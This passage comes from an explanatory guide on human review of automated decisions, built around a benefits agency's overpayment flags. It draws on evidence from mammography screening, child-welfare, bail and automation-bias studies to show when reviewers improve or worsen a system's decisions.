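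The 80% guarantee also applies to all the claims together, so the error rate can be higher than 20% among the claims the agency decides without review. A list with both answers always includes the right one, so all the misses fall on claims whose list has one answer, which are the ones the agency decides automatically. If 50 of 100 claims get both answers and the lists miss the truth 20 times, then the agency gets 20 of the other 50 claims wrong, an error rate of 40%.

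What happens to the 600 flags depends heavily on how the agency chooses the 99 test cases. If all 99 have complete records, about 89 are right and have a score of 0.1. The 80th lowest score is therefore 0.1, every list contains only "overpaid", and the agency would act on all 600 flags. If the agency draws the 99 at random from all 600, only about 59 are right and the 80th lowest score is 0.9. Both answers appear on every list, so all 600 go to the caseworker. Running the method separately on complete and incomplete records would give the split the agency wants, but only if the agency can tell which records are incomplete.

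A language model's answer can be any sentence, so nobody can list all the acceptable ones. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) adapts the method to decide only whether the model should answer. The user chooses what share of questions to answer, and the system answers those with the lowest uncertainty scores. If new questions resemble the test questions, the share answered will be close to the chosen one.

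They also give a lower bound on how often those answers will be right. Suppose the model is right on 500 of 1,000 test questions and the user wants it to answer only 40% of them. If 70% of the right answers are among the 400 least uncertain, then 350 of those 400 are right, or 87.5%. If the uncertainty score were useless, only 40% of the right answers would be among them, and accuracy would stay at 50%. So the method measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can't improve a poor score. The proof also treats the share of right answers in the test set as the true probability, so with a small test set the bound is only an estimate.

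To get a better score, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the knowledge stored in a model altered its internal activity as it produced an answer. They tested three small open models on six collections of questions. Their method beat the alternatives, but on average the models still got 25% of the questions they answered wrong. The researchers split each collection at random into calibration and test questions, so the two sets were alike. An agency whose claims change from month to month wouldn't have that advantage.

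### Signals other than confidence

The agency can't use confidence to choose which flags a person should decide, so it needs another method. The table shows which methods would send each of three wrongly flagged claims to a person. The third claim is the earlier example of $4,000 typed as $40,000.

| Method | Leaving date missing | Fruit picker, complete record | Mistyped income |
|---|---|---|---|
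| Confidence | No | Not reliably | No |
| Missing fields | Yes, if the database marks the gap | No | No |
| Unfamiliar record | No | Probably | Yes |
| Disagreement between models | Only if one has other data | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Severity | If the debt is large | If the debt is large | Probably |
| Random 5% sample | 5% chance | 5% chance | 5% chance |

Routing cases by missing fields fits this agency's main problem best. The database would have to record which months each employer reported, and the program would send the caseworker every flagged case with a missing month. The rule should count only gaps that could change the conclusion. Otherwise she would spend her day on cases that lack only an irrelevant detail, such as a telephone number.

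The marker also has to be very reliable. Each incomplete record it misses costs 7 instead of 1.35, because the agency acts on the flag without a review. In this example, if the marker misses 3 of the 300 incomplete records, reviewing all 600 flags becomes cheaper. Routing saves more when reviewing a flag and dropping one are both expensive.

Referring unfamiliar claims to a person covers the fruit picker's case. The agency can measure how much each claim differs from those the model learned from and refer the most different ones, preferably to someone who knows about seasonal pay. For language models, Xu and colleagues found that internal activity was closer to its usual pattern when answers were right. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they defined the usual pattern from questions the model had answered correctly and checked the idea on the same reference questions.

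The agency could also run two models and refer the claims on which they disagree, but two models with the same inputs will probably both accept the old wage, as the ten models in the earlier example did. A second model that used pension contributions might disagree, because contributions normally stop when someone leaves a job. But the agency could then compare the contributions with the wage reports without a second model.

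Severity and reversibility don't depend on the model. The agency might require a person's approval before it stops anyone's benefit or demands more than $1,000, whatever the model's confidence. With the costs above, reviewing a complete flag is worthwhile once a wrongful debt costs more than about 10.6. But the size of the debt is only a rough guide to harm, since $200 may be a week's rent.

An agency can also make its first step easier to undo, for instance by asking for a payslip before demanding money. If a wrong letter of that kind cost 1 instead of 10, sending one on an incomplete flag would cost 0.7, slightly less than the 0.72 for a review. This fails if the agency raises a debt when someone doesn't reply, as happened under Robodebt.

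A random sample protects few people directly, but it can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. If the caseworker checks 30 of the 600 flags and the model's 90% is correct, she should find about 27 right. She would actually find about 18, and her notes would probably show that most of the wrong ones had a missing employer report. Once the agency has a rule for incomplete records, it should keep sampling the flags that it acts on automatically. Reviewing 30 complete flags adds only 1.5 to the total cost of 705. ("Checking that the review keeps working" explains how to use such samples to follow catch rates over time.)

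### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested, in a real screening service, whether an AI system's score could be used to choose which images needed both of them.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the Transpara system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman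 for further tests.

The primary outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported this outcome. The table combines the two papers' results.

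| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was about the same. Some of the extra cancers were at an early stage and might never have caused harm, although most were invasive.

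The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the trial met its goal of showing the new method was not unacceptably worse. The trial didn't establish that the method reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, also notes that the reduction was not statistically significant.

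The routing worked because the score separated the cases well. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Radiologists found cancer in 208 of the 2,875 examinations with a score of 10, or about 1 in 14, but in only 36 of the 36,815 with lower scores, or about 1 in 1,000. The agency's 600 flags all have the same confidence, so it can't be used to separate them.

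Better routing alone can't explain the extra cancers detected, because the plan never gave an examination more readers than standard screening would have. Radiologists probably found more because they saw the marks on the images and knew the score, but the trial can't separate these effects. It also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. At least one radiologist read every image, so the trial doesn't show that the system could safely clear anyone without a radiologist.

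MASAI provides less evidence about missing information. The trial sensibly sent examinations to standard reading when the software failed to analyse them, as happened for 342 women. But it didn't test whether the AI score was reliable when an image lacked the information that mattered, and the second radiologist saw the same image as the first.

A retrospective comparison of two versions of the system suggests that this kind of gap is hard to close with a better model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0%. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the earlier image, or may not have existed yet.

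The women's own reports were the closest thing to outside information in the trial. Radiologists could recall a woman who had noticed a lump, even if her mammogram had a low score. In Lång and colleagues' analysis, such symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among examinations with scores of 1 to 9, compared with 11 of the 416 among those with a score of 10. Radiologists therefore relied on the women's reports much more often when the score was low, though these recall figures don't show how many of the women had cancer.

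## Measuring whether a reviewer improves the decisions

The last section assumed that the agency's caseworker catches 90% of wrong flags and rejects 10% of right ones. Real reviewers can be much better or worse, and some make the decisions less accurate than the system's would be alone. An agency can check this by counting how many of its reviewers' overrides correct an error and how many introduce one, provided it can establish the truth about each case afterwards.

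### Errors corrected and errors created

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong conclusion corrects an error, and overriding a right one creates an error. The gain in correct decisions is the number of errors corrected minus the number created. Suppose a system is right in a share a of cases. If the reviewer's catch rate is c and she rejects a share f of its right conclusions, she changes its accuracy by

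(1 – a) × c – a × f

The caseworker in the example has the same c and f for both kinds of record, but her reviews have very different effects.

| Employer records | Flags | Errors corrected | Errors created | Gain | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 300 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Incomplete | 300 | 189 | 9 | 180 | 30% | 90% |

Review raises accuracy only if c / f is greater than a / (1 – a). When the model is right 90% of the time, the caseworker's catch rate has to be more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right flags. If the agency bought a model that was right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99, and review by the same caseworker would lower accuracy to 90%. So a reviewer who used to raise accuracy may lower it once the agency adopts a better model, even if she reviews as well as before.

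Accuracy can also stay the same even when the reviewer changes the decisions. On the complete records, the caseworker prevents 27 wrongful debts and lets 27 overpayments go. Under the earlier costs, that exchange is worth slightly less than the reviews cost.

On the incomplete records, beating the model is too easy a test. Other plans for those 300 flags would beat it too:

| Plan | Right decisions | Accuracy |
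|---|---|---|
| Act on every flag | 90 | 30% |
| Caseworker rereads the file (catch rate 20%) | 123 | 41% |
| Toss a coin for each flag | 150 | 50% |
| Drop every flag | 210 | 70% |
| Caseworker rings the employer (catch rate 90%) | 270 | 90% |

A caseworker who only rereads the file does 11 percentage points better than the model but still worse than a coin flip. An agency should therefore compare its reviewers with the best available alternative, which might be the system alone, a person alone or a simple rule.

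### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes this kind of comparison across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The paper combines 370 results from different tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If people average 70 points alone with a standard deviation of 10, and 76.4 with AI, g is about 0.64.

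That was the average advantage of people with AI over people alone. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of –0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (–0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The last column gives the net gain from letting people change the AI's answers.

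| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over AI alone, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | –4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. That fits the figures, though the experiments didn't test it directly. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor giving an explanation significantly changed the average result.

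These experiments resemble sign-off in that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, but they are otherwise a poor guide to it. An average score counts all errors equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth having if she prevents rare but very damaging ones. The comparison is also slightly harsh, because the higher of two measured scores is often higher partly by luck. The researchers also did not separate reviewers who could obtain outside information from those who could not.

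Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative, so the analysis did not settle how well people work with language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built AI agents that find new experiments on generative AI, extract the figures and update the averages. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (–0.35).

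The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experimenters measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to –0.20 without the most unusual experiments. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers per stage. Still, two almost separate bodies of evidence show an effect in the same direction. The newest models are probably scarce in the data because peer review takes time. But the override arithmetic gives no reason to expect that they would reverse the result, since a reviewer of a more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

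Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

### The Allegheny child-welfare hotline

Call workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses public records, such as those on earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health, to estimate each child's risk of being removed from home and of being the subject of another call to the hotline. Workers see one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker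 needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

Some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries returned zeros in place of real counts and yes-or-no facts, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to the workers. Most of the scores they had seen were correct or close, but some were too low and some too high. A few inputs also differed for reasons other than the fault, such as a change in who the alleged perpetrator was.

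Because of the fault, the researchers could study how staff in a real service made decisions about children when they were shown wrong scores, a situation the researchers could not ethically have arranged. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

The workers did use the tool. Among cases that met the criteria for the mandatory label, they sent 58% for investigation before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. But they did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate a high-risk case as one that carried the label.

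The investigations mostly supported them. Among the investigated cases in the same band, social workers offered services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at disregarding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of the cases that were given it wrongly. Below the highest band, overestimated scores made no clear difference to their decisions. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have merited a visit because of what the caller said. This weaker result is still the closer parallel for a benefits agency, because its false flags are also scores that are too high.

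De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call and could open the county's own records, which still showed the correct history. They had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records, a skill that workers hired later might lack. The tool displayed only a number, and the researchers are unsure whether showing its inputs would have helped. Workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

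Because the study is retrospective, it can't show which of these conditions mattered. It also doesn't establish that workers recognised wrong scores as wrong. A worker who heard an alarming account might have sent the case for investigation whatever the score, which would protect the child equally well but wouldn't alert anyone to the fault. The recalculated score is also a weak standard of comparison, because it is itself a prediction. Whether a family was offered services is a better measure, but it exists only for families the county investigated, so nobody knows how many of the closed cases were mistakes.

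### Judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges who reviewed an algorithm's recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic American city. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason and did so in 18% of 37,855 cases. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

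Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done (the selective-labels problem described earlier), so the researchers could not count errors corrected and created. Instead, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they estimated that if the court released the 80% or so of defendants with the lowest scores, 13.8% of those released would miss court or be arrested. A judge who released the same share, 16% of whom missed court or were arrested, would be doing about 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Like the contraction test described earlier, the method uses lenient judges' cases to estimate outcomes for defendants whom stricter judges jailed.

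On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than random choice, though the 69% is uncertain by nearly 30 points either way. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. By these estimates, the defendants the judges jailed would have been less likely, on average, to miss court or be arrested than those they released.

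The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, so an agency that monitored only override rates could not have identified them. Both groups also treated the information the algorithm used in much the same way. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the others to demographic factors such as race. After the weaker judges held a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such hearings.

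Few of these judges sought out facts. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that included details of the charge and any concerns raised by court staff. Most hearings lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The results are therefore strong evidence against letting people adjust a score by impression, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer who makes enquiries.

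Agreement with a system can also reflect pressure on the reviewer. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared Kentucky bail cases with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge.

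### When the reviewer has a different aim

Some overrides look like mistakes because the person is pursuing a goal that the system does not measure. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave its judges a risk score for people convicted of non-violent felonies, so that those with low scores could be diverted from prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. The score still influenced sentencing, since defendants just inside the cut-off for diversion received sentences about 23% shorter than those just outside it. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

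One reason is that judges were often lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more but whom courts have long considered less to blame. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed it fully, the increase would have been 15 points. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

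The leniency was a series of errors if only reoffending counts, but someone who thinks that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance would record many of the same decisions as corrections. An organisation has to settle what counts as a right decision before it measures its reviewers, and it should want them to pursue only aims that it would defend in public. Judges in Virginia also used their discretion more leniently for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores, which few people would defend.

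A benefits agency has less of this difficulty, since a claimant either was overpaid or was not. But if the caseworker may also consider hardship, the difficulty returns, and the agency should record two decisions, whether the debt exists and whether to pursue it. Otherwise, waiving a debt because of hardship could be counted as a factual error.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers

Experiments can separate the effect of showing people an AI's prediction from the effect of giving them facts the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) did this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists did not perform better on average with AI predictions, but they did with contextual information that the AI lacked. The August 2026 version of the paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two results.

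Alex Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that more than 225 radiologists took part and that the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. Radiologists did better with the AI's predictions than without them when the predictions were confident, especially when they were confident that nothing was wrong. They did worse with uncertain predictions than with none.

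Two errors account for this. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose pneumonia and no pneumonia are equally likely before anyone looks. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also reports 80%. If the two estimates came from separate evidence, she could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If both came from the same shadow, she would have learned almost nothing from the AI and should stay near 80%.

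A caseworker can make the same mistake. She opens the file, sees a wage for June and takes the model's conclusion that the claimant was working as confirmation. But the model based that conclusion on the same out-of-date wage entry, so it adds no new evidence.

In a second experiment, people checked whether statements were true with the help of an AI that reported a probability. When the AI was very confident, people did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even at 95%. Moehring attributes most of this to people overrating their own information. Deferring to high confidence made sense there because the AI was accurate on those statements, but the agency's 90% is not a good reason to defer on claims with incomplete records. Training reviewers to trust a confident system makes sense only after testing its calibration on the kind of case they will see.

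Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people stop making these errors, it is usually best to give a case to either the AI or a person, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. The agency's plan is similar. It would act on complete records and send incomplete ones to a caseworker, but she would still see the flag.

### Is outside information the explanation?

The evidence suggests that outside information can help reviewers improve decisions, but is neither necessary nor sufficient. The radiology experiment is the best evidence that it helps, because the researchers controlled who received the extra facts. The hotline evidence also supports this. But the people classifying birds improved on the AI by 17 points with only the image, so a reviewer can also help by interpreting the same information better than the system does. And most of the bail judges had facts that the algorithm lacked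 but used them badly.

It probably matters how far a single fact can settle the question. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle find out the truth now, from predictions about what people will do. Whether a claimant left her job in May is a diagnostic question, and a letter from her employer would settle it. No document can show whether a defendant will come to court in August. An out-of-state address or a missing telephone number changes the odds only a little, and the weaker judges gave such facts too much weight. The hotline workers were also judging future risk, but the errors in their scores concerned past events, which they could look up.

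The case for a reviewer is strongest when a decisive fact exists, she can get it, and she knows what to do with it. Plans for human review tend to underestimate how often she can't get it. Suppose the caseworker reaches the employer for only half of the 300 incomplete flags. If she approves the flags she couldn't check, she corrects about 95 errors and creates about 5, and accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, which is still below the 70% from dropping all the flags. If she rejects the unchecked flags instead, accuracy is 80%. Her skill and effort are the same in both cases, so the 20-point difference comes entirely from the rule for flags she can't check.

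The next section covers experiments with planted errors, which address the separate question of whether reviewers look for the decisive fact when a system has already given them an answer.

### Comparing the options before deployment

The agency can run its own comparison before any letter goes out. It needs recent claims, so that it can still reach employers and the answer isn't already in the file. It then randomly assigns the claims to caseworkers working under four sets of conditions.

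| | File only | File and enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker does not see the model's conclusion | A | B |
| Caseworker sees the model's conclusion | C | D |

The gap between C and D measures how much the telephone improves the caseworker's decisions. Comparing B with D shows how much the model's conclusion adds once she has a claim to review. If B does as well as D, the agency should use the model to pick claims for checking and hide its conclusion from the caseworker. The agency should then compare all four results with those of acting on every flag and dropping every flag, which are easy to calculate once the truth is known.

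Establishing the truth about each claim is the most expensive part of the trial. A separate team should do this from payroll records, payslips and the claimant's own account, without seeing what either the model or the caseworker concluded. If the team only repeats the caseworker's telephone call, it will repeat her mistakes and count them as correct. Caseworkers in the trial should also have their ordinary caseload and time limits, because a catch rate measured with an hour per claim is a poor guide to what they would catch in ten minutes.

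For each claim, the agency records whether the flag was right and whether the caseworker approved it. The number of claims in each of the four combinations gives the catch rate, the share of right flags rejected and the gain. The agency should calculate these separately for complete and incomplete records, since the overall figures would again hide the difference. It also helps to record the evidence behind each override. If overrides that cite a document are nearly always right and those that cite a feeling are right half the time, the agency can use that to decide which overrides to allow.

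The number of wrong flags limits what a trial can show. Among 300 complete records, only 30 flags are wrong, so a measured catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With the 210 wrong flags among the incomplete records, the margin is about 4 points. Chance also affects the measured gain. If caseworkers make 54 overrides on the complete records, chance alone could easily move the gain by 14 claims in either direction, or about 5 percentage points. A 3-point improvement on those records would therefore not show that review helps.

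Judging individual caseworkers takes even more data. Angelova and colleagues left out judges with fewer than 100 cases and still found most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. But they could show that the differences between judges were not just luck. A judge whose record relative to the algorithm was 1 point worse in the first half of the period was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. An agency can make the same check by splitting each caseworker's claims in two. If those who did well on the first half also do well on the second, it makes sense to send them more of the difficult claims and find out what they do differently.

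## Designing a review that catches errors

Even if the trial in the last section shows that the agency's caseworkers catch most wrong flags when they ring the employer, they may not keep ringing. A caseworker who has just read "overpaid, 90%" may see little reason to call, especially with forty more claims to finish by Friday. The agency can influence whether caseworkers call by how it sets up the review. Researchers have tested several set-ups, although more often on paid online participants than on people doing their own jobs.

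### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which is an error of omission. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. A pilot makes an error of omission if the plane drifts off its altitude, no alert sounds and he does not look at the altimeter. At the agency, a caseworker would make an error of commission by approving a wrong flag, and an error of omission by passing an unflagged claim with an obvious overpayment in the file.

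Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish between failing to look at contrary evidence and looking at it but disregarding it. Suppose the claimant's leaving letter is in her file. A caseworker who approves the flag without opening the letter shows what they call weak automation bias. One who reads the letter but still approves the flag, because she assumes the model is right, shows the strong form. Putting the letter at the top of the screen might help the first caseworker but not the second, who has already read it. Some deference is reasonable, since a good model may be more reliable than a smudged document. Deference becomes a bias when the caseworker trusts the model more than its record justifies.

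Training people about AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

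The scores cover all six cases, so if the planted errors did no harm in the three sound ones, the physicians lost about 28 points on the other three. But both groups had AI advice, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the second group. An experiment in psychiatry (Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) included decisions made without AI. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that clinicians in that experiment did worse with a wrong recommendation than with none, so bad advice can itself do harm.

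The size of the effect varies a good deal. It depends on the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public switched from their own answer to the system's wrong one in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that studies with similar levels of automation have reached different conclusions about whether experts show automation bias at all. So the agency can't assume that a rate from another experiment applies to its own reviewers.

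### Judging before seeing the output

One reason people follow a system is anchoring, where seeing a number shifts their own estimate towards it. COMPAS is a score that many American courts use to predict reoffending. In one experiment, researchers showed online workers the same 40 defendants but lowered the COMPAS scores by up to 3 points for one group and raised them by up to 3 for the other. The group shown lower scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average and the group shown higher scores rated it at 5.96, a difference caused by the altered scores.

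People can anchor on advice even if they have no special faith in machines. Barot describes a study by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which doctors received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. The quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whichever label it had. Barot suggests this may be because the doctors had no chance to form their own view first.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether it helps people to make their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's. They paid 1,156 online workers to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, and 732 to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each estimate scored 1 minus the square of its distance from the outcome, so a perfect estimate scored 1 and an estimate of 30% for someone who defaulted scored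 1 – 0.7² = 0.51.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without a risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the risk score at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who judged first, then saw it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Having people judge before seeing the risk score worked slightly better than any other arrangement involving people, but the score alone did better still. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it raised those estimates much more for Black defendants than for white defendants. Judging first reduced this gap by about 80%.

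Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, looked at cases where the AI is wrong. They asked 199 paid online workers to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, offered a suggestion and an explanation. Some people saw these immediately. To make others think first, the researchers had them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

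| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think before they saw the AI's suggestion more than tripled their accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those. Accuracy over all the questions barely changed, because people who had to think first also turned down more good suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that accuracy on the rest was roughly 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once and 67% for those who had to think first.

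Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off with satisfaction, because people resisted wrong suggestions better when they liked and trusted the system less. This is a correlation between people's ratings of the system and their performance. On average, forced thinking made the system seem more complex but did not significantly reduce people's trust or their wish to use it. It also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped those who don't.

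Both experiments used laypeople who could not look anything up, so they provide little evidence about whether a caseworker who judges first will make more telephone calls. Another drawback of judging first, as Barot points out, is that someone who has committed herself may find it hard to change her mind. The agency can reduce this problem by asking the caseworker to write down which fact would settle the claim and who has it, instead of a decision on the claim, before she sees the model's conclusion. She would then have less of an opinion to defend and would know whom to call.

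The reviewer may still guess the conclusion if she sees only flagged claims. Mixing in some unflagged claims would prevent that, and the agency needs a random sample of those anyway. Recording her first judgment also lets the agency measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the usual measure, which counts the cases where a person was right at first but changed her answer to match a wrong output.

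### What appears beside the conclusion

Many systems show their confidence so that people know when to be careful. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that confidence is misleading. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. Each person answered alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for only half of the puzzles.

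On eight puzzles, the advice was labelled high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven other puzzles, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The misleading labels led people to accept more wrong advice and reject more right advice. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the two sets contained different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order.

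A calibrated confidence figure also can't be as good as labels that are right for every answer, because even a perfectly calibrated model is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. The figure's benefit is therefore probably smaller than 20 points. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. The agency's figure is accurate for complete records but 60 points too high for incomplete ones, so it should not appear on the screen for claims with a missing report.

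Explanations are the other common addition, and the evidence on them conflicts. Green and Chen told some people which facts had raised or lowered each risk score, and these people did no better than those who saw only the score. Ziadeh and Knoche report that in some studies, people who saw evidence against a recommendation took longer to consider it, while other studies found only extra mental effort. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the system presented evidence for and against, and 62.6% of participants looked at both sides in every round, but their reasoning did not appear markedly different from that of other participants.

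An explanation can also repeat the error it should expose. "High risk: wage recorded in June, no income declared" sounds convincing, but it repeats the model's mistake of treating a wage copied from April as one recorded in June. "June wage copied from April, no report received since" would be far more useful, but the program can display it only if somebody has stored the wage's source.

A third option is to show reviewers less detail from the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 professional loan specialists to approve or refuse applications. Some saw an AI's risk score as a percentage, and others saw only whether it was above or below 50%. The second group made the right decision 4 percentage points more often than the first, and 6 points more often than specialists without AI. They were also about 7% faster than the first group.

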